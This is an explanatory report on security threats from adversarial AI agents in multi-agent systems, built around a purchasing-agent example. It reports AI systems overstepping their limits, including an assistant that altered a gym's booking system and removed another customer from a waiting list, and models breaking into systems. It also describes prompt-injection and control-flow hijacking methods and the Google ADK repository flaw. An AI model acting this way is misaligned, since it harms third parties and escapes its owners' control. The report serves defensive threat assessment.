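# Adversarial AI agents and multi-agent systems: threat assessment and policy responses

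## Multi-agent AI systems and three kinds of hostile agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it reaches its goal or somebody halts it, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning workflow as the parts surrounding the model. Some agents can also create other agents to do parts of a job.

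A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another through messages, shared files or memory, joint decisions or delegated tasks. Businesses can use such systems to buy and sell, and most of the vocabulary can be explained with the example of a purchasing department.

### A purchasing agent and its suppliers

Suppose a company that makes water pumps has handed its purchasing to an agent. The agent watches the stock list, finds that motors are running low, asks suppliers for prices, negotiates and places an order. To do this, it needs access to the stock list, the budget, the contracts folder, an email account and a way to pay.

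The company may prefer to split the work. An orchestrator, which is an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results, then sends one agent to look for suppliers, another to compare contract terms and a third to pay. All of them may run on the same model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such systems, defines them as having at least two participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another. A single agent that queries a model five times and keeps the best answer is still one agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that agents can also interact without messages, by changing an environment they share. Two agents that both edit the pump company's stock list therefore form a multi-agent system even if they never exchange messages, and a monitor that reads only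 messages will miss this interaction.

Delegation means that one agent hands a task to another, together with some of its permissions. According to Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, so it raises the question of who must account for the outcome. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from ownership. Ownership ties an agent to the human who answers for it, while delegation gives the agent a limited right to act, which expires. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The pump company's purchasing manager could likewise own the payment agent and let it spend a fixed sum this week.

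Problems arise when the payment agent can pass its rights to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation on contract law, allows an agent to delegate part of its authority but acknowledges that this makes the chain and its conditions harder to track. It suggests a fixed limit on the chain's length as one remedy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains can also spread misunderstandings. Current models tend to carry out any request that does not violate a clear prohibition, so agents can pass along a small misreading of the original purpose without questioning it.

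Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system may follow that instruction. A purchasing agent is vulnerable in the same way to every quotation, product sheet and email it opens.

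The problem arises because an LLM receives one stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Database software handles commands and stored data differently, and programmers can enforce the separation. Developers can make an attack on an LLM harder by training the model to give priority to its owner's instructions or by labeling outside text as data. But David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem as completely as programmers fixed the comparable one in databases. He recommends assuming that an attacker can mislead the model and limiting what a misled model can do.

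### Closed and open systems

The pump company's own agents form a closed system. One owner picks the models, writes the instructions, sets the permissions, reads the logs and can switch everything off. When the purchasing agent writes to a motor supplier's sales agent, the two become part of an open system, in which agents with different owners interact and no owner can inspect another's agents.

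Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make a similar division by counting principals, their word for the people or organisations that agents act for. (Yang and colleagues use "principal" for the agents themselves.) Schroeder de Witt also considers motive, contrasting closed, cooperative systems with open ones whose members may have competing aims. Ownership and motive usually go together, though not always. Hammond and colleagues point out that two self-driving cars with different owners share an overwhelming interest in not colliding.

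In trade, agents' interests do diverge, even in ordinary dealings. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Commerce World*, built a test market in which separately controlled agents buy and sell. In their example, a buyer's agent with a private ceiling of $100 and a merchant's agent with a private floor of $90 settle on $95 without revealing either limit. Neither side is hostile, but each would benefit from knowing the other's limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) addresses the same problem for a procurement agent. The agent needs to know its own company's stock and deadlines to negotiate well, but if it reveals that a key component has almost run out, the supplier gains an advantage. The paper therefore puts the check on outgoing messages instead of denying the agent access to the figures, with looser rules for a trusted long-term partner than for a newly discovered supplier.

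Agents that are strangers to each other also have to establish who they are dealing with. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) follows the purchase of a laptop. A buyer's agent receives the request, finds a merchant's agent, exchanges proof of identity with it, waits for it to check stock, pays within a set limit and gets a confirmation. Several of these steps require checking whether the request came from the agent's real user, whether the directory that listed the merchant is honest, or whether the merchant's agent belongs to the merchant. The owner of a closed system could have settled these questions in advance. Proof of identity does not make an agent's messages safe, however, because a genuine supplier's agent may be passing on text that an attacker planted with the supplier.

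Even a closed system is exposed to outside influence, because its agents still read quotations from outside and may depend on tools that other firms wrote. But its single owner can know which agents belong. In an open system, agents can join, leave or create others during the work, and Yang and colleagues warn that a promise of safety "so long as most members are honest" means little until someone defines who counts as a member.

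### Why plain language is harder to check

Programmers were building systems of interacting software agents long before LLMs existed, and they gave those agents rigid languages. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) traces these languages from KQML, a format of the early 1990s, to its successor FIPA-ACL. FIPA-ACL messages had set fields, including sender, receiver and content, and each message had to declare which of 22 kinds of act it was, such as informing or requesting.

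Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare older methods of agent communication with those of LLM agents. When a buyer's agent asks a shop's agent for the price of item 66A in FIPA-ACL, it sends a structured message labelled "request", so the receiving program can tell what the message is for before acting on it. An LLM agent asks in an ordinary sentence, and the receiver works out from the wording that this is a request. LLM agents need no vocabulary agreed beforehand, can clear up misunderstandings as they go, and can deal with cases that no designer foresaw, in which the older systems broke down. But they are less predictable, because the same sentence can produce different responses on different occasions, and free text leaves more room to conceal something malicious.

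The pump company would notice the difference as soon as it tried to write a filter. A simple program can check that an order form names an approved supplier and a quantity under 500, but it can't establish that a friendly paragraph about delivery dates contains nothing the purchasing agent will treat as an instruction.

The older formats were not secure, because a receiver could be sure of little beyond a message's form. FIPA-ACL defined a message's meaning by what its sender believed, doubted or intended, and *CoordX Types* (2026) objects that another agent cannot check a mental state. The same paper finds no method for authenticating messages in either the original KQML paper or FIPA's specification of message structure.

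Newer protocols bring back some of the structure. A2A, for messages between agents, and MCP, which connects agents to tools, wrap plain language in a standard envelope but leave the contents free-form. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a travel agent asking a booking agent for a flight to New York. The software reads the message without error, but nothing verifies that both agents mean the same thing by "New York" or by booking a flight. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compared 18 protocols and found that they had largely standardised how agents connect and how messages are formatted, but that support for resolving ambiguity and confirming a shared meaning was sparse and uneven.

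Meaning can also be lost along a chain of messages, even when each message is acceptable on its own. Yang and colleagues note that a translation or summary may omit the origin of a claim, or the authority behind it, that a later decision needs. For example, if a supplier writes that it would prefer payment in advance, and the purchasing agent's summary tells the payment agent to pay in advance, the payment agent receives the supplier's preference as an instruction from another agent in its own system. An attacker can exploit this, but it can also happen without one.

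### Operated, hijacked and self-directed agents

An agent can be hostile in three quite different ways:

- An operated agent is one that a human attacker runs as a tool, as when a fraudster sets up an agent to pose as a motor supplier.
- A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that an outsider has turned to the outsider's purpose, as when a doctored quotation leads the pump company's own agent to pay a thief.
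- A self-directed hostile agent attacks other systems or agents although nobody instructed it, as when a purchasing agent with a Friday deadline breaks into a supplier's ordering system to move its order up the queue.

Attackers already run operated agents or something close to them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that attackers build AI models directly into their operations to scout targets, develop tools and sift stolen data. The Directorate and its partner agencies also describe a hijacking scenario much like the pump company's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers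 call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a component uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none. On self-directed agents, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats a break-in by the company's own models as evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

"Hostile" describes what an agent does to others and implies no malice. A self-directed attack doesn't require a secret plan either. The joint guidance warns that agents may find shortcuts that meet the literal wording of a goal but defeat its purpose, and a shortcut can involve interfering with someone else's property. An August 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a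 waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not undo. The other customer lost a place to an agent that was pursuing an innocent request. Few people would call this an attack, but it would be hard not to call it one if an agent with wider permissions did the same thing to a more valuable target.

The distinction between the three kinds matters because they differ in intent, responsibility and remedy. A person who means harm controls an operated agent, and the response is to block the attacker, close the accounts and, where possible, go to the police. An outsider also intends the harm done by a hijacked agent, but the agent acts with permissions that the victim granted, so the victim may share responsibility. The victim needs to revoke the agent's credentials, find the text or tool that misled it, and give it fewer permissions in future. A self-directed attack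 has no such outsider behind it. Responsibility falls on whoever trained the model and whoever set its task and limits, and the remedies are training, testing and containment. An investigator who mistakes a self-directed attack for a hijacking will search for a planted instruction that does not exist while the same model keeps running elsewhere.

Such mistakes are easy to make. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes how, when a decision is spread over several agents and recorded in separate logs, nobody may be able to tell which component caused the outcome. An attack can also involve more than one kind of hostile agent, as when an agent operated by the attacker hijacks the victim's. The same guidance lists compromised agents under "rogue agents", a term that many readers will take to mean agents acting on their own account.

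### How the field arose

Research on these questions acquired a name, multi-agent security, in 2023. That August, Mehta (2023) circulated a call for papers for the first Multi-Agent Security Workshop, to be held on 16 December in New Orleans at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers stated their thesis in its full title, *Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety*. On the workshop's NeurIPS site, they complained that people working on cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to exchange ideas. They defined "multi-agent systems" broadly, to include humans, institutions and the platforms they share with AI agents.

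Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies cooperation among AI systems and people, gave a keynote. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) outlined a report that the foundation published under the same title, with 44 authors, in February 2025. The report treated security as one of several sources of risk. It described an agent as a vulnerable extension of its principal, because anyone who gains access to the agent can obtain the principal's secrets or act in the principal's name. According to *New Report*, the foundation's accompanying announcement, most of the dynamics the report described had not yet emerged.

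In May 2025 Christian Schroeder de Witt, who had helped to organise the workshop and write the report, defined multi-agent security as a field of its own. It covers threats that arise or grow because agents interact, the defences against them, and how much those defences reduce performance. Both founding works sort the threats into taxonomies. Schroeder de Witt also found the existing research neglected and scattered across half a dozen disciplines. Neglect was no longer the main problem by September 2026, when Yang and colleagues could draw on 197 works, of which 115 had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations. They found that the field lacked a common way to describe and test attacks, and cautioned that a failure observed among several agents was not necessarily caused by their interaction.

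### The order of an assessment

That caution suggests an order for the work. An assessor begins with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, from what position and with what abilities, and what needs protecting. For the pump company, the attacker might be a fraudulent supplier who can send quotations but has no access to internal systems, and who is after the payment account. The assessor then traces the routes the attack could take, here from the quotation through the purchasing agent to the agent that pays. The tests that follow should include a comparison with the agents separated, since a single agent with the same permissions might have sent the money just as readily. Next, the assessor looks at incidents to see which of these dangers have appeared outside the laboratory, and uses expert assessments to help with questions that neither tests nor incidents can settle, such as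 how quickly attackers are likely to improve. Choosing a response comes last, because a company that has not traced the route to its payment account cannot tell whether filtering incoming email would close it.

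## Setting out a threat model

A threat model for the pump company could fit on one page, provided it is specific enough for somebody else to check. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, starts from four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job. A threat model covers the first two. Yang and colleagues want it to state how persistent the attacker is and whom the protection is for, as well as the attacker's position and abilities and the property to be protected. It should also describe how the agents are arranged, because that affects how far an attack gets.

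### Attackers and what they are after

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attack can start:

- An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, as a supplier who writes a quotation does.
- A user-level attacker works through an interface that they have permission to use, as a dishonest employee of the pump company might.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents taking part.
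- An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the stored notes, the message router or the monitoring.

An attacker's position depends on where the assessor draws the edge of the system. A fraudster who runs a fake sales agent is external to the pump company's purchasing system, but is a member of an online marketplace where both firms' agents trade. A hijacker starts outside the system and ends up controlling a member. A self-directed hostile agent has a member's access although no attacker controls it, so none of the four positions quite describes it, and the assessor has to add it separately.

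Attackers in the same position can differ in ability. Of two attackers who each control one agent, one may only be able to send messages, while the other can also rewrite shared notes, admit new agents or pass on permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also ranks attackers by how much they know about the system. They may see only its inputs and outputs, know how it fits together but lack the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or have full access. If the pump company uses a model that anyone can download, it should assume that attackers can study that model as closely as they like. The survey also distinguishes a single attempt from a campaign over many sessions. A one-time bidder can submit only one quotation to the purchasing agent, whereas a regular supplier can try again every month.

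The survey sorts attackers' positions differently from Yang and colleagues. It lists outsiders, legitimate users with bad intentions, and attackers who compromise a component, such as a model or a tool, before it reaches the system. It has no separate position for a hostile member, so it suits a single agent better than a marketplace. Yang and colleagues include the hostile member but do not list the supply chain separately. An assessor can use all five positions.

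A common mistake is to describe the attacker in detail without saying what would count as a breach. Suppose a quotation leads the purchasing agent to order 400 motors instead of 350. That could be an attack, an error or a sensible response to a bulk discount. Nobody can test for a breach until the company has written down a rule, for example that no payment over $5,000 goes out without the manager's approval, or that no supplier learns the company's ceiling price. Yang and colleagues count a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property. The choice of property can also change whether the system passes a test, since the agent may follow the $5,000 rule and still reveal the ceiling price in an email.

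The page should also say whom the threat model protects. Companies naturally list their own money and secrets, but the harm from a self-directed attack can fall entirely on outsiders. When the gym-booking assistant took another customer off the waiting list, its own user lost nothing. A threat model that protects only the agent's owner omits that kind of harm.

### The arrangement of the system

Yang and colleagues describe a system by eight features. The table gives them with answers that the pump company might write down.

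| Feature | What to record | The pump company |
|---|---|---|
| Communication topology | Which agents can message one another directly | The search, contract and payment agents each talk only to the orchestrator |
| Protocol semantics | The form of messages, and whether origin and authority travel with them | Plain sentences; summaries often omit which supplier made a claim |
| Composition | Who takes part, and which models, instructions and sources they share | Four agents on one model |
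| Coordination | How separate contributions become a decision | The orchestrator decides alone |
| State | What the agents store, who can change it and how long it lasts | A stock list and supplier notes that all four can edit, with no expiry date |
| Membership and trust | Who may join, and whom the system trusts | A fixed team, but any supplier's agent may write in |
| Authority | Who holds permissions and who can pass them on | The payment agent can spend up to a weekly limit |
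| Oversight | Who can see what the agents do | A log of messages, but none of edits to the notes |

Filling in such a table already reveals risks. In this example, a supplier's claim could enter the notes and stay there indefinitely, with no record of who wrote it.

Designs are hard to compare because the features tend to change together. If the pump company replaces the orchestrator with a group vote, it changes the topology, the coordination and probably the oversight at once, so it won't be able to tell which change caused a later fall in successful attacks. Yang and colleagues recommend varying one feature at a time where possible and reporting the others where it isn't. They also caution that interaction doesn't always make a system less secure, since the same arrangement may raise the risk with one model or role and lower it with another.

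Yang and colleagues separately list six interfaces, the points where influence crosses from one part of the system to another. At the pump company, a quotation comes in (admission) and the search agent reports it to the orchestrator (message transfer). A note about it goes into the supplier file, where another agent reads it next month (state propagation). The payment agent relies on that note when it uses its credentials (authority transfer and action). If several agents vote on a supplier, their separate opinions become one decision (collective commitment). A monitor may spot any of this and block or reverse it (detection and intervention). Yang and colleagues combine positions and interfaces into eight recurring routes that lead to seven families of risk.

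The framework suits analysis of a particular system and a particular attacker. It is less useful for finding unintended problems, because each of its routes begins with an adversary. It was also developed by classifying published research, and it is not yet clear how well it works for a company's security team.

### Published lists of threats

Hammond and colleagues start from the agents' goals rather than from an attacker. They name three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two of the pump company's agents both order motors that only one should have ordered. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as two firms' agents might during a shortage. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when suppliers' agents keep prices high.

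Seven risk factors can bring these failures about:

- Information asymmetries mean that some agents know what others don't, which can lead to deception or a failed bargain.
- Network effects let a small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures in training or in the market can favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another, which can produce feedback loops.
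- Problems of commitment and trust prevent deals that would have benefited everyone.
- Emergent agency is the appearance of goals or abilities in a group that no single member has.
- Multi-agent security covers new kinds of attack and new weaknesses.

Deliberate attack is only one of the seven factors. The report also covers harms that a search for intruders would miss, and it notes that agents with the right goals can still come into conflict if their owners' interests diverge. It acknowledges that the factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. But the scheme doesn't include attacker positions, and the pump company can't use it to find out whether a supplier can reach the payment account. It is a better guide for a regulator or marketplace operator who has to consider what a whole population of agents might do.

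Schroeder de Witt considers only security and lists eleven challenges, describing the list as incomplete. Several concern attacks in which each agent looks harmless when examined alone. In swarm attacks, many agents pool their resources against one target. In heterogeneous attacks, an adversary combines models with different strengths and restrictions. Schroeder de Witt cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while either model alone did so in less than 3%. An assessor who had approved each model separately would have had no warning of this. Other challenges include agents that undermine their overseers and hostile behaviour that develops among agents without outside involvement.

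The eleven entries mix different kinds of categories. "Swarm attacks" are a technique, "adversarial stealth" is a quality that any technique might have, and "societal threats" are defined by their victims, so a single incident can belong under several entries. The list helps prompt ideas at the start of an assessment, but it is a poor basis for counting or comparing incidents afterwards.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* is more practical, and suits teams that are building a system and want to know what to fix. It lists 17 threats with countermeasures for each, and developers can find the relevant ones by answering questions such as whether the agent plans its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. Four of the threats are specific to multi-agent systems: poisoned communication, rogue agents, human attacks on delegation and trust, and abuse of the protocols that connect agents. The guide is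 less clear about whether an attacker or the agent itself is responsible. Its summary of "misaligned and deceptive behaviours" describes agents that go wrong without malicious input, but its longer account of the same threat begins with attackers who use prompt injection. Anyone trying to separate self-directed agents from hijacked ones will have to redefine that category.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the list to real multi-agent systems. It uses MAESTRO, a method Huang (2025) set out in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang reviewed six older methods, including STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat such as spoofing and tampering. Huang considers STRIDE still a good starting point, but says it does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. MAESTRO divides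 a system into seven layers: the model, its data, the software framework, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem in which agents meet users and each other. A team then looks for threats in each layer. The ecosystem layer is especially relevant to open systems because its threats include impostor agents, rigged ratings and tampered directories.

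An online playbook, also called MAESTRO, turns the OWASP guide into a ten-phase process. The assessor supplies the system's purpose, how much risk the business will accept, an inventory of components, the likely attackers, the boundaries where trust changes and the assets worth protecting. Later phases use these answers to derive threats and countermeasures, and record the remaining risk. The playbook's *Agentic Risk Factors* adds four properties that can make a threat worse at any layer: agents give varying outputs for the same input, act without approval for each step, hold their own credentials and communicate with other agents. According to the playbook's *Overview*, the method is probably excessive for a simple call to a model with no tools, memory or autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance has expanded its own framework to ten layers in version 2.0.

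Working by layers catches ordinary weaknesses that the more academic lists omit, such as a compromised software library or a log that exposes secrets. It works best for an organisation that owns every layer. The pump company can examine its own layers but not its suppliers'. An attack that begins in a quotation and ends in a payment passes through several layers, so the playbook includes an analysis across them. A team short of time may stop before that step, after filling in the layers one by one.

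### Gaps in the lists

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, proposed 17 further classes of threat, of which they judged ten to be missing from OWASP's taxonomy and seven to be partly covered. In one of the missing classes, an agent whose job is to check work inherits permission to carry it out. In another, a planning agent forces a task through over the checker's objections. In a third, a security filter loses some of a message's context when rewriting it, which causes another agent to fetch the wrong data or data it should not have.

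Many of the proposed classes require no attacker. If a planner gives another agent vague instructions and that agent then tries actions that cannot work, that is a reliability problem, and it becomes a security problem only if it threatens something on the protected list. The verdicts on OWASP's coverage, published in August 2025, are also somewhat out of date, because OWASP's December revision added two threats, protocol abuse and supply-chain compromise, to the first version's 15. Schroeder de Witt also contributed to both the Hammond report and the list of eleven challenges, so agreement among these three documents is weaker confirmation than it looks.

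*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) assesses how well 16 security frameworks cover the risks of multi-agent systems. The researchers used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of these systems, had a certified specialist review them, and organised the risks into 193 items in nine categories. They then scored the frameworks against the items on a three-point scale, with an average of 2 as the minimum they would expect. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different behaviour, with an average of 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Five items were not covered by any framework.

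OWASP's agentic security work ranked first overall in the study with 65.3%, although the study also reports that no framework covered most of any category. Both findings can be true if the percentage is a share of the top score on a scale from 1 to 3. In that case, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the expected minimum, and a framework that addressed nothing would still get 33%. The figure therefore does not show that OWASP covers two thirds of the threats. The ranking also depends on a list of threats that an AI model drafted and few people have reviewed. The study is most useful to a team that has already chosen a framework and wants to find its gaps. It ranks OWASP highest for the design phase and a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office highest for development and operation.

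### How many hostile agents a group can tolerate

Some threat models include a limit on how many members can be hostile before the group is no longer safe. The best known limit comes from research on distributed computing in the early 1980s. Suppose the pump company drops its orchestrator and has seven agents exchange messages until they agree on whether to pay an invoice. Some of them may be faulty in the sense that computer scientists call Byzantine, which covers any misbehaviour, including telling one agent to pay and another to refuse. The classical result guarantees a sound group decision only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty (*f* < *n*/3, where *f* is the number of faulty members and *n* is the size of the group). The group of seven therefore tolerates two faulty agents and, as Yang and colleagues illustrate, loses the guarantee at three.

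Faulty agents may never reply, and a slow agent looks the same as a silent one, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from only *n* − *f* members. If two of seven agents are faulty, five replies must be enough. Any two sets of five share at least three members. Since only two agents are faulty, at least one shared member is honest. An honest agent does not tell one set to pay and the other to refuse, so the two sets cannot reach opposite decisions.

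If three agents in a group of seven are faulty, the group has to be able to act on four replies, because the faulty agents may not respond. Two sets of four may share only one member. If that member is faulty, it can vote to pay in one set and to refuse in the other, and each set may act on the vote it received. In general, two sets of *n* − *f* members share at least *n* − 2*f*. This overlap must be larger than *f* to guarantee that it includes a member that isn't faulty, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*. A group therefore needs at least ten members to tolerate three faulty agents.

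Exceeding the limit removes a guarantee, but three hostile agents won't necessarily determine the outcome. The limit also depends on how the group decides. If a trustworthy orchestrator collected all seven votes on a question with one right answer, four honest and correct agents would outvote three hostile ones. Attackers would then have reason to target the orchestrator, so the threat model would need to include an infrastructure attacker. Digital signatures, which let agents prove what others told them, can also relax the limit if messages arrive on time.

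#### Agents that share a model

An agent that accepts a doctored invoice counts as faulty even if it isn't malicious, because it does the same damage to the vote. Suppose such an invoice has a 5% chance of fooling any one of the seven agents. If the agents erred independently, three or more would accept it about 0.4% of the time. But if all seven run on the same model, follow the same instructions and read the same invoice, whatever fools one is likely to fool the others. In the extreme case they all fail together 5% of the time, about thirteen times the rate for independent errors, and a unanimous vote is little more reliable than one agent's judgment.

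Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the network effects. Yang and colleagues note that a shared model, set of instructions or source can make agents dependent on one another without any collusion, and that an observer may struggle to distinguish this dependence from collusion. An assessor can allow for this by counting shared causes of failure instead of agents. If three of the seven agents run on one model and the rest on two others, a single flaw in the first model produces three faulty agents, which exceeds the limit of two. The company would need at least four models to run no more than two agents on each, and all seven might still rely on the same supplier database.

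#### Members who can join or multiply

An attacker in an open system can add hostile agents instead of corrupting existing ones. Hostile agents make up at least a third of the group once there are half as many of them as honest agents, so the attacker needs three against five honest agents and fifty against a hundred. How hard it is to add fifty depends on what it costs to register an agent and on whether anyone checks that the agents have different owners. If registration is free and nobody checks, the one-third limit offers no protection.

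Agents that create other agents cause a similar problem even when they all have the same owner. If a hijacked agent can create two helpers, each with a vote, one faulty member becomes three. Yang and colleagues therefore want a threat model to specify how a new agent inherits trust from the one that made it, and to track changes in membership, communication and authority while the system runs.

Most published tests fix the membership in advance, which avoids the difficulty. Of the 44 evaluations Yang and colleagues examined, 42 did so, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. An assessor who uses a tolerance figure from such a test should also state who can add members to the real system, who can remove them, and how long removal takes.

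## Tracing how an attack passes between agents

A threat model for the pump company might include a fraudulent supplier who can send quotations and is targeting the payment account. But the agent that reads quotations can't pay anyone, and the payment agent never opens a quotation. To reach the money, the attack has to pass from one agent to another, which it can do only where one of the company's assumptions about its agents is wrong.

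Yang and colleagues sort the possible results of an attack into seven families of risk. An attacker's influence may spread beyond the agent it entered. Agents that should judge independently may stop doing so, or a group decision may go wrong. An agent's goal may shift, private information may reach someone unauthorized, an agent may use its authority beyond its intended purpose, or a shared service may stop working. The table shows the eight routes to these results and how many works the survey lists as evidence for each. "Established" works had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations when the survey closed, and the newer works had done neither.

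| Route | Assumption that fails | Established works | Newer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and persistence | A compromised agent harms only its own work, and removing it ends the attack | 11 | 8 |
| Misuse of delegated authority | A request from a trusted agent has a legitimate origin | 10 | 9 |
| Manipulation of group decisions | Agents that agree have reached the same view independently | 13 | 10 |
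| Leakage of private information | Information is safe if the final answer doesn't contain it | 11 | 4 |
| Disruption of shared resources | Trouble with one agent leaves the others running | 1 | 2 |
| Steering of goals | An agent keeps its goal whatever other agents tell it | 4, all indirect | 3 |
| Combination of harmless parts | Inputs that are acceptable separately are acceptable together | 10 | 5 |
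| Changes to routing and roles | Messages reach the intended agents as the sender wrote them | 7 | 7 |

The counts reflect where researchers have looked, which may not be where the danger is greatest, and many works appear in more than one row. An attack can combine several routes by spreading between agents, persisting in memory, influencing a vote and finally gaining access to a privileged tool. Yang and colleagues assembled that sequence from separate papers, and no single study demonstrates all of it. They also caution that a weakness demonstrated in a test may not be common in systems that people use.

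### Spread and persistence

An attack can spread between agents because they read each other's output. If a doctored quotation subverts the agent that searches for suppliers, that agent's report can carry the same instruction to the orchestrator, which may pass it on. Several studies have produced such spread in the laboratory. *Agent Smith* (2024), one of these studies, by Gu and colleagues, claims in its title that a single image can subvert a million agents "exponentially fast". If every compromised agent subverted one more in each round of conversation, the number compromised would grow from one to more than a million in twenty rounds. In practice, growth slows as attempts fail and fewer untouched agents remain.

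The pump company has only four agents, so how far an attack gets matters more than how fast it multiplies. A malicious quotation must get past the search agent, the orchestrator and the payment agent. If each is fooled half the time, independently of the others, one attempt in eight succeeds. A regular supplier who tries every month would then have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The true success rate per attempt is probably higher than one in eight, because all four agents run on the same model. The studies that Yang and colleagues review confirm that the pattern of connections between agents also changes an attack's reach. Here, an attack that subverts the orchestrator can reach every other agent directly.

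In some experiments, an attack was split into fragments that looked harmless separately but became harmful once the agents combined them. As a useful control, Arif and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of single fragments with that of the combination. In other experiments, an attacker altered messages between agents without altering the agents themselves. Most studies of altered messages keep the agents and their roles fixed, so they are less useful for systems that reassign roles as they run.

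When the company discovers the doctored quotation, it will naturally delete it and block the sender. That ends the attack only if no agent has copied anything from the quotation. By then the search agent may have written a note in the supplier file, the orchestrator may have used the note in next month's plan, and a helper agent may have started work using both. *Flooding*, by Ju and colleagues, showed false information spreading through a group of agents and persisting in their memories. Another study that Yang and colleagues cite considers newly created agents that inherit memory or permissions from a compromised parent. The survey finds much less research on recovery than on spread. An assessor can therefore say with some confidence that an attack can survive the removal of its source, but will find little evidence on how long a thorough clean-up takes or how to tell when it is complete.

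### Delegated authority

An agent with access to money or email can check which agent sent it a request. If the sender belongs to the same system, the request usually passes the check and the agent carries it out. Jha and colleagues (2026) studied control-flow hijacking, their term for an attack in which an outsider exploits that trust to influence which agent acts next and what it does. Yang and colleagues trace this attack stage by stage as their running example.

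The attack begins with outside content that the agents need for their work and that the system is right to accept. A trusted agent reads the content and relays a task based on it. The task looks reasonable and now comes from another agent on the team. An agent that can run code or send email then carries it out. If the orchestrator revises its plan mid-task, the attacker's task may also enter the stored plan and affect later steps.

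Each check along the way can give the right answer, because the system does accept such content, the agents do handle such tasks, and the last agent is allowed to take requests from the agent that sent this one. But none of these checks covers whether the person who wrote the content had any right to have code run or an email sent. At the pump company, a supplier may say where it would like its money sent, but it has no right to make the payment agent send it there. Somebody can detect the violation only by tracing the request back to its origin and comparing that origin with the action, so a record of the origin has to stay with the request through every summary and handover.

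Ten established works, including experiments on teams of agents that write software, give good reason to believe this route works in test systems. Yang and colleagues found less on how to take back authority once an agent has passed it on.

### The flaw in Google's repository

A case from 2026 shows the same pattern in software that Google was using. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit that other developers use to build agents. A repository is the shared store where programmers keep a project's code and discuss changes to it. Lisichkin, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, found the flaw and reported it to Google on 2 June 2026. Pillar Security published the account on 3 August.

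The repository had a public-facing agent that read contributions from strangers and could comment on and label them. It also had agents with more authority, which only trusted project members could invoke. This restriction failed because the public-facing agent posted its comments from an account that had trusted-member status. A stranger who could influence what that agent wrote could use it to invoke a privileged agent.

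Lisichkin calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent being used to attack another in a production system, but demonstrated the crossing from one agent to the other in a simulated copy. The flaw was in a live repository, where another researcher had already got the public-facing agent to repeat a harmless marker, which proved that outsiders could influence it. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation*, a security vendor's summary, states that nobody has confirmed an attack on the production system. Lisichkin also says that the repository was not compromised, though Pillar gave Google a log of other people's attempts to inject instructions. PointGuard and Pillar both sell protection for agents and gain nothing by playing down the danger, which makes their agreement on this point more credible.

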